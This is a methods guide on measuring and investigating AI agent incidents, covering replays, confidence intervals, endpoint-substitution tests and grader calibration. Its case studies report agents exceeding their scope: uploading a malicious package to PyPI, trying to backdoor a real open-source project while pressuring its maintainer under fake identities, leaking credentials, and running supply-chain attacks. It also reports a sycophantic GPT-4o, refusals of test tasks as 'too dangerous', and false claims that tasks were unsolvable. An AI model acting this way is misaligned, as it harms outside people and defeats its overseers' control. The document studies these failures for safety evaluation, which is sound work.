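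The ratio depends heavily on what else people complain about. If the new version were also slow and 400 more customers reported that, deletions would fall to 2% of its reports and the ratio to 1, even though the agent would be deleting just as many folders. If the developer instead fixed a minor bug that had caused 100 of the other complaints, the ratio would double to 6. Publicity also biases the ratio, because most people who report a deletion after reading about one will be using the current version. Many users also don't know which version they have.

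A developer could spare outsiders most of this guesswork by publishing the number of sessions for each version.

### The dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. One test asked whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the study found that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and only 2.4% in June.

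Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

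Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on this set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June snapshot classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. This confirms what Narayanan and Kapoor found about June, but the March score looks too high for a model that only guessed. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too.

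The results probably differed because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30 so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March snapshot could apparently identify easy composites but not hard ones. So the same two snapshots showed a collapse, no real change or a large decline, depending on which numbers the researchers chose.

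Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished between capability, what a model can do, and behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Much of the change was clearly in behaviour. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 gave answers that averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, the length of a bare "[No]". On coding tasks, the June snapshot added text around its code. The test counted these answers as failures because they no longer ran without editing, and the researchers did not check whether the code itself was correct.

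Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable is convincing. But the change in its behaviour matters a great deal for incident reports, and they agreed that it could break products built on the model. Software that expected bare code would have failed in June, whatever the model could still do.

### Checking whether a provider still serves the same model

Chen and colleagues knew which snapshots they were comparing. Customers often don't, especially if they use an open model such as Meta's Llama through a hosting company, which may compress the weights to save money or set them up wrongly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider's endpoint (the address where it serves the model) and to a trusted copy, and collects several completions of each prompt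 from both. For any two completions of the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which the text matches. The distance between the two sources is then

distance = average match within the trusted sample + average match within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average match between the two samples

Suppose that, within each sample, two completions match at 20 positions on average. If completions from different samples also match at 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 12, it is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16. To find out whether chance could produce such a distance, the auditor can pool the samples, split them at random many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

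In simulations with about ten completions per prompt, the test's median detection rate for altered models was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every Together AI endpoint passed. Liang disclosed that he co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

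A failed test doesn't prove that a provider is dishonest, and later work found the method less reliable than the simulations suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model at reputable providers, apparently because the providers used different serving software.

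To limit false alarms, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first measures how often the genuine model gives different answers to the same question. The questions ask for obscure numerical facts that the model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models tend to answer differently. A binomial test then checks whether a reseller's endpoint disagrees with the stored answers more often than the genuine model does. The method caught all 155 substitutions in the main experiment, with no false alarms in 16 controls, and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field.

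Other methods reduce the number of samples. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that needs a single completion per prompt from the endpoint but typically 100 from a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes avoiding those local completions by calculating how likely the claimed model was to produce each response.

Cheap monitoring over time is the most useful development for incident investigations. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. They found 37 suspected changes and estimated that hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return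 these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in models from their output alone, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding differences mean that such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and only one of the two still appears. With three samples there is a one in four chance of seeing only one token even if nothing has changed, so the researchers combined five prompts and looked for differences that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they identified changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint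 Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another monitoring method, based on ordinary prompts.

These methods can show when something changed, but not what, since new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all alter the probabilities. They also can't show that the change matters. A different reply to the letter "x" does not mean that an agent has become more likely to delete backups. To tell whether it has, the developer needs a baseline of how often the agent deleted them before.

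### The baseline OpenAI lacked for GPT-4o

OpenAI had many baselines when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and safety, along with a trial with a small number of users. Most of the results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it even though some of the experts who tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

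OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Its researchers had been studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The trial was poorly suited to filling the gap. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and the trial also used these ratings to judge the result. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a model could do well in the trial by flattering users.

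OpenAI started the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, something was clearly wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The missing baseline would have been easy to create, because OpenAI still had the earlier version. It could have given both versions the same few hundred messages, such as ones from people describing reckless plans, and counted how often each version encouraged the user. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, but it accepts that its evaluations won't catch everything. Developers therefore also need data they can search later for behaviour nobody thought to test.

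### What to store in advance

Developers should run a fixed set of probe prompts many times on every version before release and store all the outputs. The prompts must stay the same, or a change in the results could come from the prompts. Developers can add prompts to test something new, as long as they keep the old ones. The stored outputs are especially valuable once a snapshot is unavailable. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply, OpenAI maintained old snapshots for only a few months.

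The dispute over prime numbers suggests how to choose the probes. If every test project contains a backup that the agent should leave alone, an agent that never deletes anything gets a perfect score. Some of the projects should therefore contain a folder that the user wants deleted.

The set of tests should also be broad. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten replies. The line had passed weeks of internal testing, but according to InfoQ, a wider set of tests during the investigation showed that it had lowered quality by 3% on two models.

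Alongside the probes, the developer should keep a random sample of transcripts from ordinary use of each version. A sample of complaints can't show what the agent normally does. An investigator could use the random sample to check how often the agent lists a folder's contents before deleting it, and whether this changed with the update. The sample is much less useful for rare events. If the agent deletes a backup in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no deletions.

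For rare events, the developer needs counts from every session. For each version and server build, it should record the number of sessions, how many gave the agent permission to delete, how many involved tidying up and how many ended with a deleted backup. It should also note when it changes how it detects deletions. These counts take up almost no space and contain no customer text, so the developer can keep them long after deleting the transcripts.

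## How many times must the behaviour be measured?

The counts show how often the developer's agent deletes backups, but not why this particular run ended in a deletion. The two remaining explanations are a fault in build 121 of the serving software and a rare sampling outcome, and the developer has to repeat the run to distinguish them. How many repetitions it needs depends on how rare the behaviour is and where each repetition starts.

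### Reruns, replays and variations

Reruns start from the customer's request, so they estimate how often the whole process ends in a deletion. If a rerun ends in a deletion, the recorded conditions are enough to produce one, but the developer still doesn't know which of those conditions matter.

Replays show how likely the deletion was once the run had reached the chosen point. Suppose that 1 in 500 runs reaches a point where the agent is likely to confuse the backup with old builds, and that 1 in 20 of those runs deletes it. Reruns would then delete the backup 1 time in 10,000, and replays from that point 1 time in 20. Studying the deletion therefore takes far fewer replays than reruns, but the rate customers would face is 1 in 10,000.

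The developer can also start replays from different points in the transcript. In the invented transcript, the model wrote "The backup folder holds old builds, so it is temporary too" just before it requested the deletion. If the model deletes the folder in 5% of replays that start before that sentence and 95% of replays that start after it, the developer should look for whatever made the model likely to write the sentence.

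A variation repeats the rerun or replay with one condition changed, such as the serving software. Variations give the best evidence about causes because everything else stays the same. Changes to text need a control. If the developer suspects that a comment in a file caused the behaviour, it should test the file both without the comment and with a harmless comment of the same length in its place. Otherwise, the shorter prompt might account for the difference.

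### How many runs are enough

If the behaviour has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| True rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer that reruns the customer's task 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no deletion.

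The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 2.95%, the rate at which 100 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time. So 100 clean runs are still compatible with an agent that deletes the backup about once in every 34 attempts. A common shortcut for estimating the bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

Even that bound applies only to the conditions the developer recreated. The rerun may lack a condition that was present during the original incident. Anthropic's compiler bug, for example, appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. If the behaviour doesn't recur, the developer can't tell from that alone whether a condition was missing, the event is rare or the report was mistaken.

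When the behaviour does appear, the developer can calculate an exact 95% interval for its rate. The lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. Three deletions in 200 replays give a rate of 1.5% and an interval from 0.3% to 4.3%, so the highest plausible rate is about 14 times the lowest.

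Suppose those 200 replays used the old build, 118, and another 200 on build 121 produce 12 deletions. The interval for the new build is about 3% to 10%, which overlaps slightly with the first, but the builds may still differ. If they had the same deletion rate, each of the 15 deletions would be equally likely to come from either build, and the conditional binomial test gives a 1.8% chance that 12 or more would come from build 121. This is fairly good evidence that the new build deletes the backup more often. Going back to build 118 would make deletions less common but wouldn't stop them, because the agent also deleted the backup on that build.

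### Testing an explanation with replays

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. One involved Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that the company sells for cybersecurity work. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated company. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

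The model repeatedly called the environment a simulation in its chain of thought, so Anthropic tested whether a mistaken belief explained its behaviour. It ran replays from a point where the model was about to commit to the upload. In one set, Anthropic edited the tool results to make it clearer that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Uploads by the original route fell to zero only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays.

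Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This matters to a developer choosing a remedy, because a rule at the start of a long run may have even less effect.

A single transcript can also make a model look safer than it is. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. It continued the attack in most of the replays, and Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped in the original run by luck.

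In these experiments, another Claude model made up the tool results after the starting point, and those results may not have been realistic. The replays also began with a transcript that already contained misbehaviour, which the model may just have continued. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single rate, because grader errors should affect both conditions in much the same way.

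### Runs that share a task

All the calculations above assume independent runs. Runs that share a task, prompt or environment usually aren't independent, because whatever makes one go wrong is likely to affect the others. Anthropic noted that, for its follow-up questions to Mythos 5, more samples from the same actions would barely have improved the precision because the answers were so closely correlated.

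Suppose the developer tests its agent on ten projects, 20 times each, and sees 20 deletions, all in one project. The rate is 10%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. That is far too small, because the developer has learned only that the agent deletes files in one of the ten projects.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for this situation. Each group of related runs is a cluster, and the formula is

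SE = √[sum over clusters of (sum over the cluster's runs of (x − average))²] ÷ n

where x is 1 for a run with a deletion and 0 for a run without one. In the bad project, the differences from the average add up to 20 × 0.9 = 18. In each of the other nine they add up to 20 × (−0.1) = −2. The squares total 324 + 36 = 360, so the standard error is √360 ÷ 200, or 9.5 percentage points. That is about 4.5 times the first figure, and even this is rough with only ten clusters. The developer would have learned much more by testing 200 projects once each.

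Clustering matters less when the question is about one incident. For 200 replays of the same transcript, the ordinary confidence interval is fine as long as nobody uses it to draw conclusions about other customers' projects.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to turn a count into a rate. AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

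In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test. It used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Runs are a better unit than actions because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so dividing 19 by 122 would be a mistake. AISI gives the total runs for Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and traces Sol's two actions to a single run. The other figures follow by subtraction.

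| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Exact 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% is less than half the rate for Mythos 5 and nearly three times the rate for Sol. It also depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If each model had had the same number of runs and its observed rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have been about 3.4%. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and nine runs without the behaviour can't rule out a rate as high as 28%.

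The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol also calls for caution. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI did not establish that the two models faced matching conditions. One of the ranges was new, and AISI's post does not break down the ten runs by range. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the scope. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs than Sol, they could account for part of the gap. They can't explain all the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

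The runs were also not independent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one Mythos 5 agent publicly posted the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents on the same test could use them. AISI confirms that later agents found and reused what it had left. Because one run changed the conditions of later runs, the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

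AISI had disabled the filters and left the internet open, which explains how the attacks were possible. Willison (2026) found them entirely unsurprising for that reason. But agents in the other 112 runs took no such action, so an investigator still has to ask what was different about the ten runs with attacks.

AISI and Anthropic both used replays to look for an explanation, and published their results in October. According to The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the agent's actions so far and let it continue. When AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. So a mistaken belief about the target can't fully explain the attacks, and correcting that belief would be a poor remedy.

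Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point with several models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models in 0% to 13%. AISI's post describes only one such attack in the 43 runs of the original test, but most of those runs never reached the point where the replays started. The comparison between models has a similar limit, because the other three had to continue a transcript that Mythos 5 had produced and might never have reached that point through their own choices.

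### The same behaviour in a simulation

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation where agents could not reach real targets. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. When it later rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

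Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The other two models never asked. The wording of the reply was therefore one of the conditions under which the 29.2% was measured, and a variation in which the reply is "no" would be worth running.

Help Net Security gives the percentages without the number of runs, which makes them hard to interpret. A rate of 29.2% could come from 7 runs out of 24, with a confidence interval from 13% to 51%, or from 70 out of 240, with a confidence interval from about 23% to 35%.

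According to AISI, the main limitation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation, so the rate on real systems could be lower or higher. Sol's September figure of 6.3% counts completed supply-chain attacks, so it isn't comparable with its July figure of 2.9%, which counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the internet.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of these tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks and instructions. A company that knows only that Astra is "safer" or "more dangerous" than Sol can't tell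 how Astra will behave in the company's own product.

### What to report about repetitions

A report that gives a rate should also give:

- the number of runs attempted, separately for each model, task and starting point
- the number discarded, with the reason for each
- the stopping rule, meaning how the investigators decided when to stop
- the conditions they held fixed, and any condition they changed

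Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test that did most of this well. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short, so readers can score it as 11 out of 11 or, more cautiously, 11 out of 12. AISI also disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more network access than intended, so the results apply only to an attacker who is already inside the network. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

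Investigators should be especially careful to explain why they discarded runs when the reason could be connected to the behaviour. For example, if the agent deletes a folder the test software needs and the software crashes, discarding crashed runs will remove the runs the investigators want to count.

The stopping rule matters because people tend to stop when they find what they were looking for. Suppose the true rate is 5% and a developer replays a run until the first deletion, then divides one by the number of replays to estimate the rate. If the deletion comes on the second replay, the estimate is 50%. Averaged over many such investigations, the estimate would be nearly 16%, about three times the true rate. The July test had a related problem because AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert. The incident therefore determined when data collection stopped, and any run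 cut short had less time to go wrong.

Choosing a fixed number of runs in advance avoids this bias, but it can waste a lot of computing. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* proposes repeating each test item until the estimate is precise or stable enough, using a Bayesian model of all the results. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten repetitions of each, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the method is more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. Unlike the biased developer's decision to stop, this rule depends on how precise the estimate is and not on whether the behaviour has appeared, but the report should still state it.

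The fixed conditions should include the exact instructions. OpenAI explains that the prompt in the July test listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not tell agents how they could use the open internet. If someone repeated the test with a clearer prompt and saw no attacks, that would be a useful test of a remedy, but it would not show that the original result was wrong.

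### When the model or the environment has gone

If the provider has withdrawn the snapshot a customer used but still has the weights, the customer's best option is to ask the provider to run the replays and return the transcripts. A newer model is a poor substitute. When Anthropic rebuilt elements of its incidents in simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time in one task, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions roughly 30% of the time. Investigators with only the newer models would have badly underestimated how often Mythos 5 acted harmfully, though they would have learned something about the risk to current customers.

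When a run can't be repeated, searching stored transcripts can partly make up for the missing reruns. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. No developer could afford that many reruns. But investigators can't change a condition in a stored transcript to see what happens, and the search covers only situations that came up in earlier runs.

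The environment may be harder to restore than the model. GitHub and AISI removed what the agents had left behind in July, and nobody should repeat an attack on real people to see how often it happens. In a replay, investigators can return the tool results from the original transcript only while the agent makes the same calls. If it opens a file that it didn't open the first time, there is no recorded result to return. In the case of the deleted folder, a full copy of the customer's project solves this. Where no copy exists, a person or a model has to invent the missing results, and the report should mark every step that used an invented result.

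A model may also recognise that a rebuilt environment is simulated. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the rates of harmful action it measured there to the real world.

If investigators can recreate neither the model nor the environment, they should list the explanations they could not tell apart and what would have distinguished them. For the deleted folder, the explanations might be a serving fault and a rare sampling outcome, with no way to run build 121 again. The developer can still require confirmation before every deletion, which would protect customers in both cases, but it should record the cause as undetermined.

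## How reliable are the instruments that detect and classify the behaviour?

The developer counted three deletions in 200 replays on build 118. If the grader wrongly labels one clean replay in 50 as a deletion, it would report about four even if the agent never deleted the backup. Every baseline, replay and comparison of versions depends on these labels, so the developer has to know how often the instrument that produces them is wrong.

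The known cases needed for calibration differ from one instrument to another, and so do the errors to record.

| Instrument | Known cases | Errors to state |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that flags live runs | Stored runs that people have labelled, and staged runs that contain the behaviour | Share of bad runs it misses and share of clean runs it flags |
| Model acting as grader | Transcripts that people labelled without seeing its verdicts | The same two shares, for each model whose runs it grades |
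| Human reviewer | Runs that a second person labels independently, mixed with some whose answer is certain | Disagreement beyond chance, and mistakes on the certain cases |
| Severity scale | A reference case for each level | How often a reference case gets the wrong level, and whether the error is up or down |
| Clock | Events with a time from a trusted source | Typical error and worst error |

### Why most flags for a rare behaviour are wrong

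Sensitivity is the share of runs with the behaviour that the instrument flags. Specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. A developer can measure sensitivity and specificity on test cases, but positive predictive value also depends on how common the behaviour is.

Suppose the agent deletes a backup without being asked in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. This is what the developer would see in 100,000 runs:

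| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested deletion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No unrequested deletion | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The predictive value is 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8%. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of clean runs, but there are so many clean runs that these false flags far outnumber the real deletions. A developer that reported the share of flagged runs as the deletion rate would give 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true rate.

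If the agent deleted the backup in one run out of five, about 96% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A monitor can therefore do very well in a test suite full of bad behaviour and still overwhelm its users with false alarms when such behaviour is rare.

One remedy is to pass every flagged run to a second grader. If that grader had the same error rates as the monitor and its mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, it would keep 81 of the 90 real deletions and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes are probably related. For example, both could easily misclassify a run in which a customer asks the agent to delete a folder called "old_backup".

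### Recovering the true rate

If the developer knows the error rates, it can work back from the share of flagged runs to the true rate. Flags come from real cases that the instrument catches and clean cases that it gets wrong, so

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

where p is the share of runs flagged, θ is the true rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

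*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation for models that act as graders and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the example, θ = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 1 in 1,000.

The correction works here only because the example supplies the exact specificity. If the specificity is really 98.9% but the developer believes it is 99%, the monitor flags 1.189% of runs and the formula gives 0.00189 ÷ 0.89, or 2.1 in 1,000. An error of 0.1 percentage points roughly doubles the estimate. If the specificity is really 99.1%, the estimate is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

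The developer would need about 38,000 labelled clean runs to measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, the margin would be about 0.6 points, which is six times the rate the developer is trying to measure.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry this uncertainty into the result. Apart from small adjustments, their confidence interval uses the standard error

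SE = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of runs the instrument graded, m₀ is the number of labelled clean runs, and m₁ is the number of labelled runs with the behaviour. With 500 labelled runs of each kind, uncertainty about specificity contributes 0.5 percentage points, while uncertainty about sensitivity contributes about 0.0015. So when the behaviour is rare, nearly all the labels should go to clean runs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labelled cases of each kind, estimating both error rates from them, and then dividing the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible.

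Published calibrations are usually much smaller than a rare behaviour requires. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, giving a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers then corrected for these error rates across 65,704 pairs and included the calibration's uncertainty in their intervals, which is good practice. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 91% to just over 99%. That range may be adequate for a common behaviour, but it would be useless for one that occurs in 1 run out of 1,000.

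The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every set of runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when this is false. It measures graders by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect grader scores 1 and one no better than chance scores 0. When Gemma 4 31B graded two other models' answers, its J was 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. Reusing one calibration for both models in biology produced a confident ranking in the wrong order.

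The developer could make the same mistake when comparing builds or model snapshots. If an update makes the agent's explanations wordier and the monitor's specificity falls from 99% to 98.9%, the estimated deletion rate will double even though the true rate has not changed. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and checking that the values are close before sharing a calibration between them. This is sensible, but a high J does little to prevent the error when the behaviour is rare. The monitor in the worked example has a J of 0.89, and a drop of 0.1 percentage points in its specificity still doubled the estimate.

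### Calibrating a grader in seven steps

Dubois and colleagues break log analysis into seven steps. They illustrate the steps with a scanner, their term for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, which they used to investigate why their agents had done worse than expected on a cybersecurity benchmark.

| Step | What they did |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Set out to check whether something had made the benchmark results invalid |
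| Prepare a database of logs | Collected 1,247 complete transcripts from four models |
| Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs and found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway |
| Refine the question | Asked whether refusals explained the failures, and listed the signs of a refusal |
| Develop a scanner | Wrote a prompt for a model to sort whole transcripts into four grades of refusal |
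| Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's |
| Use the results | Counted refusals for each model |

They first searched for words such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed many phrased in other ways. In early trials, the model-based scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript, so they made the prompt clearer.

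On 400 validation samples, the scanner chose the right grade 99.0% of the time. Its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. F1 combines sensitivity and predictive value, and its maximum is 1. These are very good results for a behaviour that is fairly easy to recognise. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model they describe.

An F1 score is also a poor guide to how well an instrument detects a rare behaviour unless the validation set contains that behaviour at a realistic rate. The deletion monitor would score 0.94 on 500 bad runs and 500 clean ones, but 0.15 in live use, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, with the number of cases behind each, is better.

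While reviewing the results, the researchers found agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this and reran the scanner on the validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping some labelled runs aside for the final check whenever possible, because a rubric adjusted to fit particular cases will do well on them.

The choice of validation cases matters as much as their number. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from every grade, from cases near the threshold, and from runs the scanner did not flag, which are needed to find what it misses. The clean runs should include difficult ones. For a deletion monitor, a session in which the customer asked for an old backup to be deleted is a harder test than one in which the agent deleted nothing. Specificity measured only on easy runs will be too high, much as GPT-4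 scored higher on easy composite numbers.

### Checking the people who supply the labels

Human labels are the usual standard for judging a grader, but people also make mistakes and disagree. Labellers should see runs in random order, without knowing the scanner's output or what result the researchers expect. If the label involves judgement, such as whether an action was harmful, at least two people should label each case.

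Raw agreement between two reviewers is misleading for rare behaviours. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 runs and each flags ten, but only five of the runs are the same. They agree on 990 runs, or 99%. Yet two people who each flagged ten runs at random would agree on about 98%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two reviewers, removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

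A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A value of 0.49 suggests the reviewers understand the rubric differently, so they should discuss the runs they disagree about and rewrite the unclear part. For larger groups of reviewers, Dubois and colleagues suggest Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

Severity scales need a written definition and an example for each level, because models tend to cluster their scores around a few values. For the coding agent, level 1 might be deleting an empty folder, level 3 deleting a backup that the customer can restore, and level 5 deleting a backup that the customer cannot restore. If a reviewer later rates the deletion of a restorable backup as 5, the developer can point to the level 3 example.

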